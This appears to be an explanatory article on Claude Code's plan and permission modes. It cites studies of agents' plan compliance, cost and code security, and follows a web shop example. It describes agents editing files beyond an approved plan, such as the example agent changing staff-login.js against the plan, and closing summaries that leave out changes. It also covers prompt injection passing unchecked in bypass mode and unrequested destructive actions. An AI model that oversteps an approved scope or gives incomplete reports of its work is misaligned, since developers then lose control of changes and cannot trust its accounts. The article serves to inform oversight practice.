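In Claude Code, the user's answer to the approval prompt sets the permission mode for the rest of the session. The wording of the first "yes" option depends on how the session is set up.

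| Answer | Permission mode afterwards | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, and use auto mode" | Auto mode | Edits in the project, and other actions that the classifier allows |
| "Yes, auto-accept edits", if auto mode is unavailable | Accept edits | Edits in the project, and common file commands there, such as `mv` and `rm` |
| "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS (no further prompts) for this session", if the session started with bypass permissions enabled | Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |
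| "Yes, manually approve edits" | Manual | Reading |
| "No, keep planning" | Plan mode | The same as before |

According to Anthropic, the classifier in auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder, except edits to a short list of protected files, such as Git's and Claude Code's own settings. It mainly reviews shell commands and network access. If the web shop's agent makes an unplanned change to the payment code, neither the developer nor the classifier reviews that edit first.

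Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask questions, which is a drawback when the code differs from what the plan assumed. The agent still asks questions if the developer's request explicitly relies on that, so the developer can add a sentence such as "Stop and ask me before you change a file that isn't in the plan."

With automatic edits, the agent still needs permission to run the tests and most other commands, but it can delete files in the project without asking. Git can't restore uncommitted files such as .env.

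The bypass answer replaces the auto mode answer in the menu, so a developer who always picks that position can turn off almost every later prompt by habit. Claude Code then asks for approval only in a few cases, such as a command that matches one of the user's "ask" rules or an attempt to delete the home folder. Anthropic warns that this mode gives no protection against prompt injection, so if a hidden instruction got into the plan, nothing checks the commands that follow from it. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments.

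Manual approval can end sooner than the developer intended. When auto mode is available, the terminal version adds the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to its prompts for shell commands. Choosing it approves the command and also stops the prompts for later edits. Leaving plan mode with Shift+Tab also switches to auto mode if auto mode is available and bypass permissions isn't, so the agent can start editing before the developer has approved a plan.

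### How the plan reaches the editing phase

In the version of Claude Code that Ronacher examined, the harness read the plan file from disk when planning ended, and the agent then worked from that file. A correction the web shop's developer makes in the file reaches the editing phase even if the agent loses track of the chat.

The conversation normally carries over too, but it can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once. Bui describes how OpenDev starts hiding older tool results when the conversation reaches 80% of that limit and has a model summarise the conversation at 99%. The agent is likely to lose details from early in the planning phase first.

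Keeping the conversation also keeps material that the developer doesn't want. The web shop's first plan was to remove the last_seen column, and that plan is still in the conversation along with the corrected one. Any hostile text that the agent read while planning is still there too.

Claude Code's optional `showClearContextOnPlanAccept` setting adds an answer that approves the plan and clears the planning context. The agent then starts editing with plenty of free context and without the rejected ideas, but it loses the reasons for the decisions. The planning prompt that Ronacher found told the model to write down only its recommended approach, not the alternatives. Such a plan might not mention `last_seen`. An agent that has only the plan could notice the column, decide that the new table makes it unnecessary, and remove it after all.

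OpenDev's Planner has its own conversation and returns only the location of the plan file to the main agent. If the main agent needs the code that the Planner read, it has to read the files itself.

Before approving the plan, the developer should therefore write into the plan file every decision that must carry over to the edits. For the web shop, these include the expiry time, excluding staff logins, keeping last_seen, and using a separate database for tests. This takes a minute and helps with all three arrangements, because even a shared conversation can lose its early messages.

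### Limits on files outside the plan

Neither Anthropic nor Bui describes a mechanism that limits edits to the files named in the approved plan. Claude Code's limits depend on the type of action and the folder. OpenDev's main agent keeps a list of tasks, and the harness delays ending the session if any are still open. This can catch a planned step that the agent skipped, but it doesn't prevent edits outside the plan.

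A harness could not easily extract such a limit from the plan. In Claude Code, the plan has no structure beyond its text, and the planning prompt called only for the paths of "critical" files. An agent could follow that instruction and still leave out files it needs to change, and a strict limit would then block those edits.

The developer can use permission rules to limit which files the agent may edit without asking. In Manual mode, an allow rule for each planned file, such as `Edit(./session.js)`, should let the agent edit those files freely, while an edit to any other file still brings up a prompt. Writing twelve rules is tedious, but the developer then finds out as soon as the agent tries to edit a file that isn't on the list. The developer has to remove the rules afterwards, or they will also apply to the next task.

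For a file that must not change, a deny rule is better than an instruction in the chat. The classifier takes such instructions into account, but it doesn't review ordinary edits in the project, so for those edits the instruction works only if the model follows it. A deny rule for staff-login.js blocks any edit to that file, even if the model attempts one.

### How closely agents follow a plan

Without such rules, the agent follows the plan only because the text is in its context. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such a plan "only advisory". They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, in which four models tried to fix real issues from GitHub projects. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. Other runs had a modified plan or no plan.

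They scored each run by multiplying three fractions and taking the cube root:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. If an agent finds the code and fixes the bug but writes no tests, coverage and order are both 0.5 and fidelity is 1, which gives a score of about 0.63.

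The models differed in how they departed from the plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, while DeepSeek-R1 often left out phases or did them in the wrong order. Compliance was higher in runs that fixed the issue, but this may not mean that following the plan helped, because a difficult bug could make an agent both abandon the plan and fail. On a harder set of tasks, average compliance was 13% lower.

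When the researchers put the plan back into the conversation every five steps, the agents departed from it less and fixed more issues. In a long session, a developer could similarly ask the agent to reread the plan file before each major step. However, the study's plan was a general routine, not a list of files that a user had approved.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), the agent wrote its own plan for each task, and nobody reviewed or approved it. The paper compares four "planning modes", which are styles of planning rather than read-only phases: writing a fixed list of steps, revising the list along the way, dividing the task into subgoals, and trying several competing plans.

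In the set-up most like an ordinary coding agent, the model wrote a plan and then worked in the usual loop with the plan in its context. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the planned order. Extra actions in between didn't count against it. The results for 500 coding tasks, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model | Average steps in plan | Plans followed in order | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
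|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6 | 25.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4.8 | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5.6 | 12.1% | 13.3% | 4.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three sets of tasks, including this one, but the 12.1% in its results is outside that range.

The test is strict, which makes these percentages look more alarming. An agent that completes five steps of its plan and skips the sixth counts as not having followed it, so longer plans have more chances to fail. The agents could also take at most 24 steps in the environment per task, and some may have reached that limit before they finished.

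The checking program is imprecise as well. On a sample of 100 household tasks, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. It is often unclear whether an agent has followed a plan, even to a person reading the whole record.

Oota and colleagues also tried harnesses that build the plan's structure into the loop, for example by handing out one subgoal at a time. With the best of the four styles, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 44% of coding tasks, up from 36%. Some of the improvement may come from dividing up the work rather than from holding the agent to its plan.

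Neither study counted edits to files outside a plan or tested the commercial tools with a user-approved plan. Still, both give developers good reason to check that the agent's edits match what it proposed.

### Comparing the plan with the actual changes

*Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the plan with the diff, a list of the differences between two versions of a project. For every edit, the planning agent declares the target file and whether the edit will modify, add or remove something there. Renaming counts as one removal and one addition. A separate agent, which makes the edits, can read, write and search within files, but it can't list folders or run shell commands, so it has little opportunity to look for other things to change.

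The system then compares the project before and after the edits. It treats the diff as the record of what happened and uses the declarations only to check whether the editing agent followed the plan. A developer using any tool should likewise treat the diff as the record, because an agent's closing summary can leave out a change that the diff will show if Git tracks the file.

Wang and colleagues evaluated only the plans, so they don't report how often the declared and actual changes matched. But their results show that a mismatch can come from an incomplete plan. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro plan changes to Codex, which has 2,267 source files, and compared the files it chose with those in plans by two stronger models. Without extra help, its plans named on average 55% of the files in one model's plans and 49% of those in the other's. In a project with only six files, the figures were about 75%.

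The stronger models' plans may be wrong too, so these percentages don't measure errors exactly. Still, in a large codebase, a plan's list of files is better understood as a forecast. When the agent changes an unlisted file, it may have gone beyond its task, or it may have found something missed during planning.

### A handover procedure

The web shop's developer can prepare for this before approving the plan:

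1. **Start a new branch.** The developer commits any unfinished work and runs `git switch -c sessions-table`. Everything that differs from the main branch afterwards is then part of this task.

2. **Copy the plan's file list** to a place outside the project. The agent may update its plan file while it works, and the comparison needs the version that the developer approved.

3. **Set rules for the risky steps.** Auto mode normally lets the agent push code to any branch of the repository, including the main one. If a push to the main branch releases the shop's code, the developer needs an "ask" rule for `Bash(git push *)`. The staff login file gets a deny rule if the developer is sure that it should stay as it is.

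4. **Choose the approval.** Manual approval suits the changes to session.js and the database, since the other edits depend on them. The developer can read these edits one by one and then switch to automatic edits for the repetitive changes.

5. **Compare the changed files with the list.** In a separate terminal, the developer runs `git add -N .`, which makes Git include new files in the comparison, and then `git diff --no-renames --name-status main`. Git marks each file with M for modified, A for added or D for deleted. It is worth doing this once after session.js and again at the end, because an early departure from the plan is cheaper to correct.

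6. **Return to planning if the difference involves a new decision.** In Claude Code, the developer puts `/plan` in front of the next request. OpenDev's agent can start its Planner again by itself, for instance when a failing test reveals a deeper problem, and the new plan takes account of the edits already made.

The comparison has to use file names, not just the number of files, because twelve changed files could include one that wasn't in the plan and leave out one that was. The list also doesn't show what changed inside each file. If the agent forgets that logging out must delete both cookies, the file list looks the same, so the developer still has to read the changes.

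### Twelve planned files and fourteen changed ones

Suppose the web shop's developer approved the revised plan without adding a deny rule. The agent reports that it has finished and that the tests pass. The plan named twelve files, and the diff shows fourteen. All twelve planned files are there, along with these two:

- A create-sessions.sql
- M staff-login.js

An unplanned edit is acceptable if the approved goal requires it and the agent isn't making a decision that belongs to the developer. Passing tests are not enough to justify keeping it.

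The new file, create-sessions.sql, creates the sessions table. The plan included the table but listed only existing files. The developer can accept this addition, but only after reading it more carefully than any other file, because the script will eventually run on the live database. It should create the table with a column for the basket and do nothing else. A line that removes last_seen would be a serious fault, and the agent could have included one because the rejected plan was still in the conversation when it wrote the script.

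The change to staff-login.js is different because the plan excluded staff logins. The agent moved them to the new table as well, perhaps to keep the code consistent. The new code may be good, but nobody has considered what happens to employees who are logged in during the release, and the plan's rollback covers only customers.

The developer restores the old version with `git restore --source=main -- staff-login.js`. Other files may already depend on the agent's version, so the developer runs the tests again and logs in as a staff member. If both succeed, the task continues with thirteen files, and the developer adds create-sessions.sql to the list. If the staff login fails, customer and staff logins are more closely connected than the plan assumed. The developer should then return to plan mode instead of asking for a quick repair, because the shop now has to decide whether to move staff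 logins too.

An extra file can also show that the agent's search was incomplete. If the agent had changed a receipts page because that page reads the old cookie, the edit would be necessary, and the developer could accept it if it follows the same pattern as the others. But the search may have missed other files too. Before merging the branch, the developer should search the whole project for the old cookie's name and for any settings the code uses to refer to it indirectly.

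## What planning first costs and saves

Planning first takes time at the start of a task and may save corrections later. Three tests published in 2026 measured parts of this trade-off: one in spreadsheets, one on standard coding problems and one on the security of new web applications. None of them had a professional developer critically review a plan for an existing codebase, as the web shop's developer does, so the results apply only partly to that kind of work.

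### Time and tokens in the Excel study

Kumar and colleagues tested their Excel prototype with 24 people in February 2026. Each participant did one task with plan mode and a similar task with the ordinary agent, which started editing the workbook immediately. Some built a personal budget and a schedule from scratch, while others searched large datasets for a holiday and a film. Everyone had up to 20 minutes per task, and most finished sooner.

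| Average per task | Plan mode | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Tokens the model generated | 11,000 | 17,000 |

Tokens here are the short pieces of text in which a model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

Planning added 1.6 minutes per task, or 18%, even after the time it saved on refinement. Participants explained more of their requirements at the start. In plan mode, the agent asked 99 questions and participants directly answered 88 of them. They stated 44% of their requirements in those answers and only 14% after the agent had edited the workbook. With the ordinary agent, they stated over 41% as refinements to finished edits.

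The model generated 35% fewer tokens in plan mode, but the bill may have fallen by less. Kumar and colleagues estimated only the tokens the model wrote, and an agent normally rereads the conversation each time the harness calls the model. Some of the saving may come from smaller workbooks. In the budget task, the median workbook had 4.5 tables with plan mode and 10.5 with the ordinary agent.

Those extra tables added little. The median budget covered 9 features, such as types of expense, with plan mode and 10.5 without it. Of the 24 participants, 22 said they were very satisfied with the workbook made with plan mode, and 23 said so of the one made without it.

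Even so, participants preferred plan mode on nearly every question, including how well they could communicate with and steer the agent. The preference was strongest among people who built a workbook from scratch and those with longer tasks. Nine participants who gave at least four requirements upfront in both tasks enjoyed the ordinary agent more. Seven said it made changing things along the way easier or quicker.

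Participants liked plan mode, but only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan. Only two edited its text directly, although 14 praised being able to. The unchanged plans may have been good, or participants may have accepted them without much thought. Kumar and colleagues suspect that automation bias, a tendency to go along with a computer's suggestions, played a part.

The participants were regular spreadsheet users, not professional programmers, and almost none had used an agent in a spreadsheet before. The tasks were about 15 minutes long, which left little time for an early mistake to spread, so the study may understate what planning saves on a change like the web shop's. But the introduction to plan mode included a demonstration of its controls, which may have made people like it more. Microsoft was also testing a feature for its own product. Only 24 people took part, so a few slow sessions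 could account for much of the 1.6-minute difference.

### A running task list in four models

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a coding agent with and without planning, keeping the rest of the harness the same and involving no user.

Planning in these experiments meant keeping a running task list. The harness instructed the model to write a plan before its first action, gave it a tool for updating the plan, and added the current version to every later request. The agent could edit files throughout, with no human approval at any step. The results therefore show how a written plan affects the model, but not what a read-only phase or human review would add.

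The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people have checked. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Solved without the list | Solved with it | Cost per issue without | Cost per issue with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
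| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

The list nearly doubled the weakest model's success rate, which was the only statistically significant difference in solved issues. Without the list, the model ended 68.6% of its runs without editing a file, usually because it stopped while still looking for the relevant code. The list cut that share to 27.8%. The model also took almost four times as many turns with the list, which explains the higher cost.

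For the two strongest models, the list cut costs by about 30% and 32%. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points (ten and two issues out of 500), which could easily be chance. These models took about a quarter fewer turns, mostly because they did less checking after a fix. Fan and colleagues call the dropped checks redundant, which they were for the benchmark's score, but a developer may want a check that covers something the benchmark doesn't test.

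Nemotron-3 120B fits neither pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the model cost over a third more to run with the task list and solved slightly fewer issues. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved the same number of tasks either way, but the list cut its cost from $0.38 to $0.28. The effect of a task list can evidently depend on the work as well as the model.

Claude Code no longer offers its task-list tools on newer Claude models unless the user turns them on, according to an Anthropic changelog entry from 10 September 2026. The entry gives no reason. Perhaps newer models stay on track without a list, though Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a list might still save money. The change doesn't affect plan mode.

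### The security of planned applications

Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) compares the actual plan modes of three products. A researcher at Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, asked Claude (Sonnet 5), Cursor (Composer 2.5) and Codex (GPT 5.5) to build a small document portal where users could log in to upload, search and comment on files, and administrators could manage users.

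Each of the three models built the portal once in its default mode and once in plan mode, producing six applications. When an agent asked a question during planning, the researcher picked the recommended or top answer. Datadog's automated scanners and Claude's code review feature then checked the code. The review feature ran on Sonnet 5, one of the three models, so that model reviewed its own work.

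The researcher found "no meaningful correlation between plan mode and more secure code." All six applications had the same serious flaw, which let any logged-in user open other people's documents. The request hadn't said that documents were private. During planning, the agents raised choices such as which framework to use, but never asked who should be able to read a document.

Otherwise, planning affected each model differently:

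- **Composer 2.5** produced the worst flaw of the test in plan mode. If whoever installed the portal forgot to set a secret key, the program used one written in its code, and anyone who knew that key could pose as an administrator. The unplanned version had no flaw that severe.
- **GPT 5.5**, without a plan, wrote a portal that could reveal the codes for resetting passwords. The planned version fixed this, but people who signed up at the same moment could gain administrator rights during the initial set-up.
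- **Sonnet 5** added a separate step for strengthening security in plan mode, but users of the finished portal couldn't download documents.

The account of the Sonnet 5 pair is inconsistent. According to its comparison, the planned version had protection against forged requests that was "entirely absent" from the unplanned one. But according to an earlier passage, the unplanned version had this protection on every route that changes data, and the planned version had it on only some routes. The pair is therefore weak evidence for or against planning first.

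The two kinds of checking also gave conflicting results. Datadog's scan of the source code found 32 security weaknesses in the three unplanned applications and 5 in the planned ones. Composer 2.5 alone went from 29 to 2. By that count, planning helped Composer 2.5 most, yet Claude's review found Composer 2.5's planned application the least secure of all six. A count gives a minor weakness the same weight as a flaw that exposes the whole system.

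This test is too small to show whether plan mode makes code safer. A model can write quite different code each time it gets the same request, so with one run per mode, any difference within a pair may be chance. The flaw found in all six applications is stronger evidence, but only about what happens when this request omits this rule. The researcher also concluded that the prompt mattered more than the mode, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because every run used the same prompt.

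Accepting every recommendation also removed most of the human review that plan mode is meant to allow. A reviewer who asked "Who can open this document?" could have caught the shared flaw in any of the three plans. If the web shop's developer later wants a page of past orders, they should specify in the request that customers may see only their own. Adding that sentence takes a few seconds, and the developer then doesn't have to rely on the agent to raise the question.

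### Whether plan mode prevents damage

No study found so far measures whether plan mode reduces damaging actions such as deleting data, although one may exist. Kumar and colleagues measured effort and opinions, Fan and colleagues measured solved issues and cost, and the Datadog researcher examined finished code.

The nearest figures come from Anthropic, which compared auto mode with manual approval of each action. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the severity of the harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

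Because Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, these percentages don't show how often ordinary work goes wrong. Users also chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make that mode look worse. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions in either group began with a plan.

Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass permissions mode. In the terminal, plan mode doesn't block edits in these sessions, so it may often protect less than users expect.

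### Auto mode becomes the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Sessions on Enterprise plans or with an API key still started in Manual mode at first. Version 2.1.283, which *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) dates to late September, made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those of organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data rules.

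Anthropic justified the change largely with its study of paid testers, in which auto mode stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). Those customers may already have been more productive, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of their quality.

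The other argument is that reviewing every command takes attention. Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* that this review becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

These arguments apply to approving each action, not to approving a plan. Aleinikov writes that auto mode "replaced plan mode as the default", but Claude Code's built-in default had been Manual mode. Plan mode still works as before, as Aleinikov also explains, but many developers used to switch it on to begin serious work, and sessions now begin in a different mode.

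Forgetting to use plan mode matters more under the new default. In Manual mode, the developer had a last chance to switch to planning when prompted before the first edit. Auto mode removes that prompt.

### The case against a separate mode

*Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) bases its argument on the failure of Nuanced, a desktop coding app that Nadeem had built. In Nuanced, the user and the AI worked out a detailed specification before any code existed. The app then implemented the specification and checked the code against it.

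Nadeem writes that plan modes served to give the agent precise enough instructions and to help people understand what they were building. In Nadeem's view, the first purpose is becoming obsolete because newer models can explore a large codebase and make reasonable assumptions. The second matters more than ever, but Nadeem considers plan mode the wrong tool for it, especially as developers run more agents in parallel. One likely reason is that five agents produce five plans, and the developer has to understand them all before properly approving any.

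Nuanced's users showed little interest in the specifications, which were long and written by AI. Nadeem found them painful to read too. The company responded by adding a guided tour of each specification, which put even more text on the screen. Nadeem also came to think the app forced people to finish thinking too early, since building part of something often changes what they want.

Nuanced may have failed because its documents were long, in which case its failure isn't evidence against short plans. The Excel prototype limited plans to seven sentences, and most participants liked working that way. But the Excel study supports Nadeem's other complaint, because the people who refined their workbooks in both modes were the least enthusiastic about plan mode. Fan and colleagues' results only partly support the claim about better models. A written plan didn't help the stronger models solve more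 issues, but it lowered the cost of solving them.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a better model can find out by itself. Some decisions, such as whether the web shop may sign out its customers, aren't in the code. Datadog's test was also missing a decision of this kind, and none of the three models supplied it. Better models reduce the need to explain how to do the work, but somebody still has to state the rules that exist only in people's heads. Plan mode helps with this only if the agent asks or the user notices what is missing.

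Ronacher plans with his agent but objects to having a separate mode for it. He asks the agent for clarifying questions, answers them in a text editor, and revises a shared file with the agent until he is reasonably happy. He thinks a suitable prompt and a file produce much the same behaviour as plan mode, and he feels more in control of a file he can see and edit. He points out that pi, another coding agent he uses, has no plan mode, and that Amp was removing its own in December 2025. He concedes that a prompt can't reproduce the approval screen at the end of plan mode.

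A plan file substitutes best for plan mode when the developer gives the agent every permission, as Ronacher does, because plan mode then relies on instructions anyway. In an ordinary session, replacing plan mode with a file also removes the harness's block on edits, so an agent that treats the plan as finished can start changing code. A developer who mainly wants an editable plan can keep plan mode and its block, since Claude Code now opens the plan in a text editor on request.

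### Work that still suits plan mode

Aleinikov would keep plan mode for large refactors, unfamiliar codebases and research by several agents in parallel, and recommends auto mode with deny rules, ask rules and a sandbox for most other work. Using plan mode for parallel research partly answers Nadeem's point, because agents that can't edit files can't overwrite each other's work, but someone still has to read their reports.

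Several people value planning when the work is unclear. The researcher at Datadog Security Labs still sees benefits in plan mode despite the security results, because it can suggest unfamiliar options and makes it easier to change direction. In June 2025, Willison (2025) described asking models for written implementation plans. The plans often listed parts of the codebase that he hadn't realized would need changing, and usually cost 15 cents or less. But he gave the models the code without using a read-only mode, so his experience supports written plans in general rather than plan mode specifically.

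Anthropic still recommends planning. Its course page *Plan Mode* describes the mode as a design review held while changing the approach still only means editing a document. It adds that the plan, its revisions and who accepted it are logged. A company that must show who authorised a change may want that record even if planning saves no time. None of the three tests measured the record's value.

For irreversible work such as high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review what the agent does. A user who approves a plan and then switches to auto mode doesn't fully follow that advice unless risky commands still prompt for approval.

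Kipruto and colleagues let users who have their own way of planning turn off Gemini CLI's plan mode in the settings. Doing so also removes the tools the agent uses to enter and leave the mode.

### Using plan mode under the new default

The web shop's team can make plan mode the starting mode for one project by setting `defaultMode` to `plan` in the project's `.claude/settings.json` file. This works for terminal sessions, but the VS Code extension doesn't take its starting mode from the project's settings, so developers who use it have to set `claudeCode.initialPermissionMode` in their own settings. If most requests are small fixes, starting every session in plan mode would waste time, and it makes more sense to type `/plan` in front of larger requests.

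Developers who switch modes with Shift+Tab can approve a plan by accident, because the same shortcut accepts the plan while the approval prompt is open. To leave plan mode without approving, they have to press Esc first.

The published figures come from work too different from the web shop's to use in the earlier rule on when to plan, but the developer can collect better ones. For each of the next twenty medium-sized requests, the developer could toss a coin to decide whether to plan first, then record the total time until the change is ready to merge, including corrections. The experiment should exclude requests that could destroy data. Twenty requests are too few to detect a difference of a minute or two, but they would show whether planning regularly takes ten minutes instead of three, and how often a first plan needs an important correction.
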